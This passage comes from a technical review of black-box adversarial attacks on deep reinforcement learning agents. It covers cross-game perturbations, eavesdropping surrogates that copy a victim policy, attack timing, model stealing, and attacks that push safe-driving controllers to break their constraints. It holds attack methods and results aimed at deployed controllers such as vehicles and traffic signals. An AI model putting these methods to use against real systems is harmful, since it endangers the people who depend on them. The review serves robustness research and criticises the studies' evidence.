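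The effect of algorithm differences was less clear-cut than in Huang and colleagues' experiments. On HalfCheetah with a budget of 0.2, an attack network trained against a SAC agent harmed a DDPG victim more than one trained against a DDPG agent did. Pan and colleagues suggest that SAC explores more widely during training and so exposes more of an agent's weak points. They also found that randomizing everything at once did not always help, which they attribute to unstable transfer between reward functions and between algorithms.

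In some tests the randomized attack did more harm than the white-box FGSM and PGD attacks. Those two reduced the value of each step separately, while the attack network had learned to reduce the return over a whole episode, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much knowing the weights helps an attacker.

In the supplement, Pan and colleagues divided the victim's reward under each attack by the magnitude of its reward under PGD, because rewards varied widely between settings. The ratio can be used to rank the attacks, but it can't show how much performance the victim lost because it doesn't include the victim's reward without an attack.

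The attacker also knew more than the paper's framing implies. The observation vector kept the same layout throughout, and the changes to the dynamics were changes of mass. The simulator discarded extra numbers when the action vector was too long and filled the gaps with zeros when it was too short. So the attacker always had a simulator of the right robot, with the right sensors in the right order. The paper supports the narrower but still useful conclusion that an attacker doesn't need the exact masses, and probably doesn't need the exact network depth.

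Pan and colleagues conclude that owners can defend an agent by protecting information about its reward function. That seems optimistic, because their reward functions rewarded quite different behaviour, and someone who watches a robot walk can usually tell that its task is to walk. Keeping only smaller details secret, such as the penalty on energy use, would leave the attacker with a much milder mismatch than the one Pan and colleagues tested.

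### Perturbations carried from one state or game to another

The attacks above on game-playing agents compute a new perturbation for each frame. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (AAAI 2022), asked whether a perturbation direction computed in a single frame would also work in other frames and other games. An MDP (Markov decision process) is the formal description of a task, so each game here is one MDP.

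The victims were agents trained with double DQN, a variant of DQN, on six Atari games. For ordinarily trained agents the procedure was:

1. Pick a random frame from a random episode.
2. Search for a small change that makes the agent's choice in that frame non-optimal. Korkmaz used two search methods. The Carlini–Wagner method (C&W) keeps the ℓ2 length of the change small. The elastic-net method (ENR) also penalizes the sum of absolute changes, which concentrates the change on fewer pixels.
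3. Rescale the result to a fixed ℓ2 length and add it, unchanged, to every frame of a different episode.

Korkmaz chose the perturbation length so that random Gaussian noise of the same length had almost no effect. Impact, the measure of harm, is the fall in score divided by the fall that would result from taking the worst action in every state. It is 0 when the agent loses nothing and 1 when it does as badly as possible. Each value below is an average over ten episodes.

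| Game | New direction in every frame (ENR) | One direction, same game (ENR) | One direction, another game (ENR) | One direction, another game (C&W) | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.022 | 0.078 |
| RoadRunner | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.919 | 0.027 |
| JamesBond | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.304 | 0.038 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.036 | 0.054 |
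| TimePilot | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| Pong | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 | 0.045 |

The columns for directions from the same game and from another game correspond to very different attackers. Korkmaz found the same-game directions using the victim's own network, so that attack is white-box for one frame and blind afterwards. The directions from another game come from an agent trained on that game, so the attacker needs neither the victim's weights nor its environment. No other result in this section avoids using a simulator of the victim's task. With the elastic-net method, the directions from another game caused between 31% and 99% of the possible loss.

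In several games, perturbing every frame in the same direction did more harm than using a new direction for each frame. The clearest case is JamesBond, where new directions pushed the agent towards different wrong actions at different times, while the fixed direction kept pushing it towards the same one. Repeating that action stopped the agent from jumping far enough to clear obstacles. In CrazyClimber, the agent got stuck in a state that almost any other action would have freed it from. Of the actions that the perturbation changed, 71% became the same action in CrazyClimber, compared with 19% in TimePilot.

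Korkmaz gives an argument for why one direction can work in many states. Suppose a policy scores each action a by a weighted sum w_a · s of the pixels and takes the action with the highest score. Adding a multiple of w_b to every frame raises the score of action b by the same amount. As long as the weight vectors are not too similar, the other scores rise less, so a large enough multiple makes the agent choose b everywhere. If b is a bad choice in many of the states where the agent earns its reward, the return falls sharply. A random direction barely changes any of the scores. This argument covers only a linear policy within one game, so it does not explain why a direction taken from an agent trained on RoadRunner should work on JamesBond.

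In half of the Atari games, a direction from some other game did about as much harm as a direction from the game itself, or more. Directions transferred both to and from RoadRunner. To explain this transfer, Korkmaz proposes that different games contain correlated non-robust features, the fragile but predictive patterns that appear in theories of transfer between classifiers. In a later summary, *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz reports that the visual similarity of two games is uncorrelated with how much harm a direction does when transferred between them.

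Shared features could explain these results, but there may be a simpler explanation. The games in the table where fixed directions do the most harm include some where repeating a single action is disastrous. In those games, a perturbation that pushes a network strongly towards any one output could succeed without matching a feature that the victim learned for its own game. Korkmaz's evidence on action shifts is compatible with both explanations.

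The impact of a direction taken from another game depends heavily on the search method. On CrazyClimber, such a direction had an impact of 0.993 with the elastic-net method and 0.036 with C&W, which is no better than noise. The same drop occurred on BankHeist and TimePilot. An attacker who cannot test on the victim has no sure way to know which method will work, which game to borrow from, or how large to make the perturbation. Korkmaz could set the size by checking how much noise the victim tolerated. Korkmaz also reports that directions from ordinary agents harm agents trained to resist perturbations.

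A smaller experiment varied the agent's design. Korkmaz computed directions on a double DQN agent with prioritized replay, which makes the agent revisit surprising experiences more often, and a duelling network, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action. On Pong, these directions had an impact of 1.0 on agents with both additions, either one alone, or neither. Directions from another game had an impact between 0.966 and 0.995, while the impact of noise never exceeded 0.075.

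This result supports only limited conclusions. Prioritized replay changes the training but not the network, so the duelling layers are the only architectural difference. On Pong, nearly every direction in the main table removes nearly all of the score, so a worse-matched surrogate would not show up as worse. The same test on TimePilot, where transfer is weaker, would have been more informative.

### What the simulator gives the attacker

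The main requirement for this kind of attack, as Xiao and colleagues stated in 2019, is access to the original training environment. Korkmaz's cross-game directions are the exception, and Pan and colleagues relaxed the requirement without removing it. The black-box attacker in the 2026 Breakout experiments still had this access because it could play the victim's game.

In Atari experiments, researchers usually train the surrogate and the victim with the same emulator and preprocessing. An outsider attacking a deployed agent would have to guess or discover these choices. A perturbation computed for an 84×84 input is of little use against a network that takes a differently cropped image, and none of these experiments varies the preprocessing. They therefore measure how well an attack transfers when the seed, the algorithm or some part of the task differs and almost everything else is the same.

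An attacker who has the simulator can also test an attack before using it on the real victim. They can train five surrogates and attack each one with the other four, which gives a reasonable estimate of how well the attack will work on a victim trained in a similar way. Huang and colleagues did this, using other agents they had trained as the victims. The estimate fails if the real victim learned from private data, in a simulator that only its owner has, or with a reward nobody outside has seen, and the attacker would get no warning.

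The computing and data needed to train a surrogate also limit these attacks. In 2017, a good Atari agent could be trained in two days on a rented machine, and the attacker needed about as much computing for each surrogate as the owner had used for each agent. An attacker may be unable to train an equally good surrogate if the victim's training took a large computing budget or years of data from real machines. The surrogates in these studies were trained to play well, so the results don't show how much an attacker could do with a poor one.

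## Experiments in which the attacker only eavesdrops

An attacker without a simulator can still learn by watching the victim run. Inkawhich and colleagues (2019, published at the autonomous agents conference AAMAS in 2020) studied how much harm an attacker could do after reading only some of the victim's observations, actions and rewards.

One example is a vehicle that streams camera images over a wireless network to a server, which runs the trained agent and sends actions back on a separate channel. Encryption may protect only one of the channels, so it makes sense to consider the signals separately. Rewards are probably the hardest to intercept, because a deployed agent whose weights no longer change doesn't need them, so they may never be sent.

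### Four levels of eavesdropping

Inkawhich and colleagues define four threat models, or sets of assumptions about what the attacker can read. For each one, they propose a model that the attacker can train on the intercepted signals.

| Signals the attacker reads | What the attacker trains | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Observations (S) | Next-frame predictor, the "psychic" | The next frame |
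| Observations and rewards (SR) | Value estimator, the "assessor" | The discounted sum of the rewards that followed |
| Observations and actions (SA) | Action classifier, the "imitator" | The action the victim took |
| All three (SRA) | Any of the above, plus a second next-frame predictor that also receives an action | As above; used together to choose when to attack |

**Observations only.** This attacker does not know the victim's goal or even how many actions it has. It trains a next-frame predictor to minimise the squared difference between the predicted and actual next frames. Such predictors usually take the action as an input, but this attacker can't see it, so the model learns the average next frame given the victim's habits. If the victim always moves its paddle up when the ball is rising, an accurate model has to predict a higher paddle position. The model therefore learns part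 of the policy without seeing any actions. Some of its training is wasted on predicting movement that the victim does not cause, such as that of the fish in Seaquest.

**Observations and rewards.** After each game, the attacker computes the discounted sum of later rewards for every recorded observation. With γ = 0.99, a point won 50 steps later adds 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61. The attacker standardises these sums and trains a network to predict them. As with the next-frame predictor, the attack perturbs observations to lower the network's output, which makes the position look worse than it is. This may not make the victim choose a worse action, but a good policy and a good value estimate probably rely on many of the same pixels.

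An attacker who sees the victim's observations and actions can copy the policy directly by training a classifier to predict the action from the observation. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the copy gives to the action the victim took. The attacker then runs ordinary FGSM on the copy. If the actions were real numbers, the copy would predict a number instead of a class.

**All three signals.** With everything visible, the attacker can also decide when to attack. Perturbing fewer frames makes the attack harder to detect. In 2017 Lin and colleagues had proposed a rule for attackers who hold the weights, which is to attack only when the victim's scores for its best and worst actions are far apart. An eavesdropper has no such scores. The value estimator has only ever seen one policy in action, so on its own it can't tell how much a different move would cost. Inkawhich and colleagues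 get round this in three steps:

1. For each possible action, use the second predictor to generate the frame that would follow.
2. Estimate the value of each generated frame.
3. Turn the values into probabilities with a softmax and subtract the smallest from the largest. Attack if the difference reaches a threshold β.

Suppose the ball is about to reach the victim's paddle in Pong, and the estimated values of staying, moving up and moving down are 0.5, 0.4 and −1.5. The softmax gives 0.49, 0.44 and 0.07, so the largest and smallest differ by 0.42. With the ball at the far end, the values might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and the difference is 0.03. A threshold of 0.2 would select the first frame and skip the second. The first step is the weak point because the predictor also learned from one policy, so its estimates are guesses for moves that the victim rarely makes in a given position.

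### The experiment and its results

The victims were DQN and PPO agents playing Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. Inkawhich and colleagues used the small network from the 2013 DQN paper for both the copy and the value estimator. They chose a network that differed from the victims' so that the attacker would gain nothing from knowing the layout of the victims' networks.

To train each model, they let the victim play until it had filled a store of 100,000 labeled observations. They trained on the store for 30 passes in batches of 64, then repeated the process until they reached 2.5 million training iterations. If one iteration is one batch, each store lasts about 47,000 iterations, and the whole run uses about 53 stores, or 5.3 million observations. The attacker needs no simulator, but at 15 decisions per second it would have to watch roughly four days of uninterrupted play.

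Before attacking, Inkawhich and colleagues found that small amounts of uniform random noise significantly lowered the agents' scores. They blame the narrow training data, because Atari frames never contain the noise, occlusion or changes of lighting found in photographs. A successful attack on agents this fragile would be poor evidence of transfer, because any disturbance might have worked. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore attacked only agents trained with random noise added to their frames. These agents were more robust and lost little of their normal score.

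The attack perturbed every frame at five budgets under both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms, and returns were averaged over ten episodes. The baseline was a surrogate trained in the victim's own environment with the victim's own algorithm. In all four games, the copy trained on watched actions did about as much harm as this surrogate, possibly because the copy learns from the states the victim visits, while the surrogate learns from its own play. In the theory above, a copy can match every recorded action and still have a useless gradient, but that problem doesn't seem severe in these games.

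The value estimator generally needed a larger budget to cause the same harm. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting an exact number from rare, noisy rewards. The next-frame predictor was generally the weakest, which is unsurprising given how little its attacker can see, but on Breakout it roughly matched the surrogate and the copy.

Their explanation for Breakout is that its next frame is predictable from the current one. Pong has an opponent and Seaquest has fish and enemy submarines, whereas in Breakout the ball and bricks follow simple rules, so the main thing left to predict is where the victim will move its paddle. Learning to predict the frame then amounts to learning the policy. This is plausible but rests on one game out of four. A direct test would add random movement to Breakout and check whether the next-frame predictor lost its advantage.

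Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, fit the ranking. On a Seaquest frame, the surrogate's map looked very similar to the victim's, and the copy's was the next closest. The value estimator responded less to the player's submarine and more to the objects around it, while the next-frame predictor responded to anything that moved. Of the available evidence, these maps bear most directly on the hypothesis that a proxy needs only a similarly shaped input gradient, but there are only a few of them and they don't measure gradient agreement.

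The iterative attack with momentum, which follows a running total of rescaled gradients, was no better than the single-step attack. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to the overfitting described earlier. A next-frame predictor has a very different loss from the victim's, so fitting a perturbation more closely to the predictor may make it less effective against the victim. This is convenient for the attacker, because one gradient per frame is quick enough to compute while the game is running.

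### Choosing the moment

Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, had already shown why timing matters, using an attacker that had access to the weights of an A3C agent playing Pong. With ε = 0.001, perturbing every tenth frame did little harm. Perturbing only the frames where the agent's value estimate was high did far more, although the two attacks altered about the same number of frames per game (125 and 120).

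The eavesdropper's version of the timed attack from Inkawhich and colleagues did markedly better than attacking at random moments, in runs of 30,000 steps with perturbations computed on a surrogate. It did worse than Lin and colleagues' rule applied to the surrogate, but that comparison favours the surrogate, which supplied both the timing and the gradients. Timing should help most in games with a paddle, such as Pong. Inkawhich and colleagues think that noisy value estimates limit their method.

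### Predicting a sequence of actions

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, also start from recorded observations and actions, but reach a much less favorable conclusion about the attack. Their model is a sequence-to-sequence network, a type developed for translating between languages. It takes the victim's recent observations and actions, plus the current observation, and predicts the victim's next action or next ten actions.

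They recorded 500 episodes per task, kept 90% for training and tested on the rest. The attacker doesn't know how much history the victim uses, so they tried different lengths, training each candidate for 1% of the full number of passes and keeping the most accurate. The tasks were Pong, Space Invaders and Cartpole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart using four sensor readings. Against DQN agents, the accuracy on held-out play was:

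| Task | Accuracy, next action | Accuracy, next ten actions | Past steps used (one action / ten actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 93% | 83% | 50 / 50 |
| Space Invaders | 86% | 82% | 10 / 5 |
| Pong | 97% | 97% | 2 / 10 |

So a passive observer can predict a trained agent very well, at least while nobody is interfering with it. Zhao and colleagues then computed FGSM and PGD perturbations on the model and added them only to the victim's current frame, because they assumed an attacker can't change frames already in the victim's memory.

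Their third attack was Gaussian noise, which uses no information about the victim. On Cartpole they compared the attacks on three kinds of agent: DQN, A2C and Rainbow, a version of DQN with several later improvements. FGSM and PGD changed the victim's action more often than noise of the same ℓ2 length but did not lower its score much more. On Space Invaders and Pong, too, no attack significantly outperformed noise. The results varied widely between runs, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the state in which the attack begins. The necessary perturbation length depended heavily on the game. A length of 0.8 was enough to make the Pong agent fail, compared with at least 4.0 for Space Invaders. Spread evenly over one 84×84 frame, these lengths change each pixel by about 0.01 and 0.05.

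One proposed explanation applies to any copy of a policy. The model is trained only on recordings of the victim playing normally. Once the attack starts to work, the victim drifts into positions missing from the recordings, where the model's predictions are worse, and the attack weakens. The attacker also cannot tell which wrong move would do the most damage if the victim has never made it.

Cartpole is a poor test for a difference between noise and a computed perturbation, because the √n advantage of an aligned perturbation over random signs is only 2 for four sensor readings, compared with 84 for a single Pong frame. The Pong result is surprising, and it suggests that the model's gradients matched the victim's poorly, that the agent was very sensitive to any noise, or both.

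### An attack with a delay

Zhao and colleagues did find a use for the ten-action model in what they call a time-bomb attack. The attacker perturbs one frame so that the victim's action changes several steps later, and leaves the frames in between clean. They computed the perturbations on a model of a DQN agent, applied them to A2C and Rainbow agents, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The attack succeeded more often on A2C than on Rainbow, and more often on Space Invaders than on Pong.

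The main results use perturbations of up to ε = 0.3, almost a third of the range from black to white, and success rates rose above 70% for every agent and game only when ε exceeded 0.7. A single altered frame is hard to detect by looking for repeated interference, but a person would immediately notice a change this large.

It is also unclear how much control the attacker has. One wrong move changes the course of the game, so the action five steps later will often differ anyway. The attack should therefore be judged by how much more often it succeeds than a single burst of equally strong noise. Zhao and colleagues observe that the changed course often does little harm to the score. Their motivating example is a fuel truck that crashes after a delay long enough for the attacker to get away, and changing one action in Space Invaders falls far short of demonstrating such an attack.

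### Random noise as a baseline

Zhao and colleagues conclude that earlier studies had a serious gap in their method because they did not compare their attacks with noise. For example, suppose an agent's return is 300 normally and 100 under a transferred attack. If noise of the same size lowers the return to 120, then 180 of the 200 lost points can be produced without a surrogate, recordings or a gradient. The experiment would still show that the agent is fragile, but it would be weak evidence that perturbations transfer.

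The criticism applies to some results more than others. Kos and Song tested uniform noise in 2017 and found that it barely affected their A3C agent on Pong at up to 0.02 per pixel, but severely degraded its play at 0.05 or more. FGSM with access to the agent's weights succeeded at budgets between 0.001 and 0.005, so the general effect of noise probably contributes nothing to an attack that works at 0.001. Transferred attacks often need larger budgets, at which noise starts to do harm by itself.

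Noise does less damage on some simulated robots. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues tested an undefended PPO controller for Hopper, a one-legged robot, with ε = 0.075. Noise lowered its return from 3,168 to 2,915, while two attacks that used the controller's weights lowered it to 1,505 and 779. But on Walker2d, as described earlier, the first of those two attacks was almost exactly as weak as noise. Even an attacker with the weights can fail to do better than noise if the attack optimizes the wrong objective.

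Two eavesdropping studies from the same year reached apparently opposite results, most likely because their victims differed. Inkawhich and colleagues trained theirs to withstand noise, which removes most of the damage that noise can do and leaves the effect of the computed direction. The agents that Zhao and colleagues attacked had no such training, so noise alone may have done most of the possible damage. The two studies also used different models and measured perturbations differently, so this explanation needs to be tested by using the same copy to attack both kinds of victim. Training against noise also seems to make the attacker's task harder, since Kos and Song found that retraining on noise gave their agent some protection against FGSM as well.

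### Later work

According to the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), most later attempts to use gradient attacks without the victim's weights still imitate the victim. The survey also lists an attack by Zhang and colleagues that learns Q-values from the victim's recorded trajectories. Learning the Q-values requires only eavesdropping, but the attack as they ran it still needs the gradient of the victim's policy, so it is a white-box attack.

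The most useful follow-up on noise is *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024), which attacks agents that decide when to charge and discharge a building's battery. The agents receive 31 features drawn from real recordings, including weather, electricity prices and power use. The attacker trains a copy of the agent on past observations and actions, then runs a one-step gradient attack on the copy.

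Broda-Milian and colleagues first attacked with access to the agent's weights, and found that changing its actions does not necessarily raise electricity use much. Their best-performing agent with discrete actions chose among 20 levels of charging and discharging. The simplest attacks changed about 99% of its choices, but mostly to a neighbouring level, so electricity use rose only from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.93 of what the building would use with no controller. They therefore added a final layer to the attacker's model that keeps only the highest score for charging and the highest for discharging. The gradient then pushes towards switching between the two. The same layer also works on a copy of the agent.

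Random noise needed almost ten times the budget to change the agent's actions as often as the attack on the copy did, and it caused no significant rise in electricity use at any size up to ε = 0.2. The attack on the copy cancelled the controller's entire saving at ε of about 0.13 for the agent with 20 actions, and about 0.06 for an SAC agent with real-valued actions. These results are much better evidence that eavesdropping works than a fall in return alone would be. Perturbations above 0.03, including both of these, were statistically detectable, but the test compared altered readings with the true ones, which a real operator would not have.

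They also raise an alternative that studies of Atari games tend to ignore, which is that an attacker who can record and replace observations can replay old ones from a moment when the victim did what the attacker wants. A computed perturbation is better when the attacker can't change every input, such as the controller's internal clock, or when the victim has rarely taken the desired action. Otherwise, replay would make a sensible second baseline, since it needs no copy of the policy and no gradient.

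*A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control* (2026) limits the attacker to logging the reports from one approach to a junction and the signal phases that the controller chooses. A copy trained on this partial view predicted the phase with an accuracy of about 0.79, compared with 0.99 for a copy trained on the full observation. Perturbations computed on the weaker copy still transferred to the real controller, even though the attacker altered only the queue lengths and not the waiting times. An eavesdropper may therefore not need the whole observation, at least when the inputs are a few meaningful quantities rather than thousands of pixels.

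*Model Extraction Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Based Controllers* (Sajid, Shen and Shoukry, 2023) combines eavesdropping with knowledge of the task. The attacker uses the reward function and the system's dynamics to produce a set of candidate controllers, then watches the real controller and keeps the candidates that match its behavior. This should require less observation than training from scratch, but the attacker must know the task, a requirement that snooping was supposed to remove. The paper aims to estimate the controller and does not develop perturbations.

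### Reading and rewriting every frame

These attackers eavesdrop to learn about the victim, but to carry out the main attack they must also intercept each observation, compute a gradient on their own model, add the perturbation and deliver the result before the victim acts. At 15 decisions per second, that leaves less than 70 milliseconds. Broda-Milian and colleagues reasonably argue that an attacker who can change the observations can probably read them too. The reverse is much less safe to assume, because someone who picks up a wireless camera feed can't necessarily replace it.

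Attacking only at chosen moments lets the attacker alter fewer frames, but they still have to read every frame to decide whether to attack, and they also have to make a prediction for every possible action. Kos and Song instead reused perturbations. They computed a new one only every tenth frame and added the most recent one to the frames in between, and the attack on Pong was as effective as when they computed one for every frame. They had the agent's weights, but an eavesdropper could try the same method, reading one frame in ten while still altering all of them.

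## Experiments that copy the victim from its recorded behaviour

The eavesdroppers described above copied the victim in the simplest way, by training a classifier on recorded pairs of observation and action. These recordings contain only one action per step, which reveals little of what the victim computed, and nothing about situations the victim never met. Some researchers have therefore recorded the victim's scores as well as its actions, and others have let the copy practise in a replica of the environment. The most recent work uses recordings to infer which situations the victim avoids.

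### Copying the scores

Xiao and colleagues based their copying attack on policy distillation, a method for training one network to reproduce the outputs of another. The attacker collects pairs (sᵢ, qᵢ), where sᵢ is a short sequence of observations and qᵢ is the list of Q-values that the victim computes for it. The copy outputs its own list, q̂ᵢ, and training minimises

L = Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) · ln[pᵢ(a) / p̂ᵢ(a)], with pᵢ = softmax(qᵢ/τ) and p̂ᵢ = softmax(q̂ᵢ).

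The loss is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they diverge. Raising the temperature τ evens out the probabilities, which is why the method is said to match softened scores.

Suppose a Pong agent scores staying, moving up and moving down at 1.0, 0.9 and −0.5. With τ = 1 the copy's targets are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10, and with τ = 5 they are 0.37, 0.36 and 0.27. A recording of actions would contain only "stay". The scores also show that moving up rated almost as high as staying, so a small perturbation could probably make the agent move up, while making it move down would take a much larger one.

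If the loss reaches zero, the copy's scores equal the victim's divided by τ, plus a constant that is the same for every action in that state and cancels in the softmax. For a victim with two actions, FGSM on the copy would give the same signs as FGSM on the victim at any τ, as long as the match also holds in a small neighbourhood of each recorded observation. With three or more actions, τ changes how much each of the other actions counts in the gradient.

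A deployed DQN agent sends out only its chosen action. To get the full list of scores, the attacker has to run observations through the victim and read its output layer, so this attack needs query access even if the observations come from ordinary play. The formula also applies only to agents that output a score for each action. A DDPG controller has no such scores to soften, so a copy has to match its output vector instead.

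Xiao and colleagues tested copies with the same network structure as the victim and copies with a different one. On the driving simulator TORCS, at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, attacks built on either kind of copy did more harm than attacks built on surrogates that the attacker had trained separately. They published the comparison as plots, without the numbers needed to calculate what share of white-box damage the attacks achieved. The different structure was also only a mild change, with three fully connected layers in place of two.

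Inkawhich and colleagues found in the same year that attacks made with a copy trained on actions alone did about as much harm on Atari games as attacks made with a separately trained surrogate. Copying's advantage on TORCS might come from the extra information in the scores or from the different task. Training two copies on the same recordings, one from scores and one from actions, would distinguish between these explanations.

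### Letting the copy practise

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *Adversarial Exploitation of Policy Imitation*, assumed an attacker who records the victim's observations, actions and rewards and also has a replica of its environment. They trained the copy with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, a method designed to give an agent a head start from an expert's recorded play. Its loss has four parts. Two of them measure how badly the copy's Q-values predict the recorded rewards, over one step and over ten. Another penalises large weights. The part that does the imitating is

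J = maxₐ [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a*).

Here a* is the victim's recorded action. The margin m(a) is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the copy gives the victim's action a value of 5.0 and the alternative 4.6, the loss is 5.4 − 5.0 = 0.4. The loss is zero only when the copy's value for the victim's action is at least 0.8 higher than its value for every other action.

The victims were DQN, A2C and PPO agents trained on Cartpole. The copy first trained for 5,000 updates on the victim's recorded behaviour. It then practised in the replica, adding its own experience to its memory while always keeping the victim's. After 100,000 steps it had not yet learned an optimal policy.

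In one attack, Behzadan and Hsu trained another agent to decide at each step whether to interfere. When it interfered, the victim took the action that the copy ranked lowest. The victims lost about 490 points of return per episode with 5,000 recorded observations, and between 478 and 487 with 1,000. The attacker interfered only 6 to 11 times per episode.

These results are weak evidence about copying, because the experiment assumed that every perturbation produced the action the attacker chose. The cart can only go left or right, so the worst action is always the one the victim didn't choose. Assuming an unattacked episode lasts 500 steps, as in the paper's other experiment, the pole fell within about 9 to 23 steps, so the attacker interfered at a large share of them.

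In their other attack, they computed perturbations by running FGSM on the copy with ε = 0.01, kept those that changed the copy's action, and counted how often these also changed the victim's. The table gives the average count per 500-step episode.

| Victim | 5,000 recorded observations | 2,500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 175 | 78 | 3 |
| A2C | 156 | 151 | 22 |
| PPO | 174 | 113 | 75 |

With 5,000 observations, the attack changed the victim's action at about a third of the steps. With 1,000, it almost stopped working against DQN but still changed 15% of the PPO agent's actions. Behzadan and Hsu argue that the attack improves because more demonstrations bring the copy's training data closer to the victim's. The number of changed actions can't confirm this, because it falls both when perturbations fail to transfer and when FGSM finds fewer that fool the copy. Behzadan and Hsu also don't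 compare the attack with random noise or report how much return the victims lost.

Rewards are often hard to observe, and the attack in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2020) does not need them. The attacker runs the victim in its normal environment without altering its observations, and sees only states and actions. A recurrent network first identifies the family of the victim's training algorithm from the sequence of actions. Knowing the family could help an attacker craft perturbations, since Huang and colleagues found that perturbations transferred better from surrogates trained with the victim's algorithm.

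The attacker then trains a copy by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A discriminator network learns to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the victim's, while the copy learns to behave in ways the discriminator cannot easily distinguish from the victim's.

Chen and colleagues distinguish an accurate copy, which earns about the same return as the victim, from a faithful one, which acts like the victim even when the victim makes mistakes. They report accuracy of up to 100%, fidelity of up to 97%, and better transfer of adversarial examples. Fidelity matters more to an attacker, because two agents can earn the same return while acting differently. But Chen and colleagues measured fidelity on states reached without an attack.

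### Inferring what the victim avoids

Fan and colleagues use demonstrations to attack safe reinforcement learning controllers, which learn from a task reward and a separate safety cost. A simulated car, for example, earns reward for driving and incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends past a boundary. The attacker wants to raise the cost, but doesn't know the victim's weights or the safety rule. It has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour per victim (6,000 steps on the robot tasks) and a matching environment that supplies the task reward.

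From these the attacker builds a constraint model, a surrogate policy and a dynamics model. The constraint and the surrogate come out of the same training loop, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning. The idea behind it is that a safe controller gives up some reward to obey its rules, so places where a reward-seeking learner goes and the safe controller doesn't are probably forbidden. The loop runs as follows:

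1. The learner acts in the environment for 20 episodes.
2. The constraint model ĉ trains on observations from both sources. It should output −1 for those in the demonstrations and +1 for those the learner reached. Its loss is the average of (ĉ + 1)² over the first group and (ĉ − 1)² over the second, divided by two.
3. The learner trains to earn task reward while paying an internal cost of log(1 + max(0, ĉ)), with a cost limit of zero.
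4. The loop repeats once, and the attacker freezes both models. The learner becomes the surrogate.

This process uses no true safety labels, so the constraint model separates the demonstrator from the learner by marking any difference between them, including harmless clumsiness by the learner. Only the attack results can show whether it has found the real rule.

The surrogate is only loosely a copy of the victim, because it is never trained to match the victim's actions and the demonstrations shape it only through the constraint. It also has just 12,000 steps of its own experience. Its design is closer to that of the separately trained surrogates above than to that of Behzadan and Hsu's imitator.

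The third model, f, learns to predict the next observation from the current observation and action, using only the demonstrations. Training uses sixteen episodes and validation uses four.

### The composed gradient

At each control step the attacker reads the observation oₜ and looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

ĉ( f( oₜ, π̂(oₜ + δ) ) ),

where π̂ is the surrogate. The surrogate receives the perturbed observation and picks an action, the dynamics model predicts where that action leads, and the constraint model scores how forbidden the destination looks. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of three slopes: how the score changes with the next observation, how the next observation changes with the action, and how the surrogate's action changes with its input.

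In an example with invented numbers, a car is near the right-hand boundary. The score rises by 2 for each unit the car moves right, and each unit of steering to the right moves the car 0.5 further right. The surrogate steers left when it reads a position too far to the right, so its steering falls by 3 for each unit added to the reading. The score therefore changes by 2 × 0.5 × (−3) = −3 for each unit added to the reading. This is negative, so the attacker lowers the reading. With ε = 0.1, the reading places the car 0.1 further from the boundary than it is, so the surrogate steers 0.3 further right and the predicted position moves 0.15 towards the boundary.

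The dynamics model receives the clean observation because the perturbation doesn't move the real car. If it received the perturbed observation, the search could raise the score by shifting that observation without changing any action.

Two of the three slopes describe the task, so they are the same for the surrogate and the victim. Only the last depends on the policy, so transfer can fail there. If a change in the reading makes the victim steer the opposite way from the surrogate, the perturbation pushes the victim's car back towards safety.

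### Safety costs in simulation

Fan and colleagues tested one victim in each of five environments: four robot tasks from Bullet-Safety-Gym and one map in the driving simulator MetaDrive. They averaged the results for each condition over 50 episodes. The maximum cost per episode is 300 on the robot tasks, and MetaDrive episodes last up to 1,001 steps.

| Environment | What adds to the cost | Budgets (ε) | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
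|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.05 to 0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 |
| CarRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 |
| DroneCircle | Crossing a side boundary | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 |
| DroneRun | Leaving a corridor or speeding | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 |
| MetaDrive | Driving above 10 km/h | 0.003 to 0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 |

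At the largest budget, the CarRun and DroneRun victims broke the rules for about 85% of the longest possible episode. On MetaDrive, the attack is much less effective than the ratio of 11.93 to 0.01 suggests, because 12 speeding steps are about 1% of a full episode.

The fair baselines for the demonstration attack are attacks with the same access, here random noise either drawn from within the budget or set to its limits. The demonstration attack beat all of them in 12 of the 15 combinations of environment and budget. In 7 of those 12, it also beat two attacks that used the victim's own reward and cost critics. Those two attacks pursue different objectives, so this result doesn't measure how much access to the victim's weights helps an attacker.

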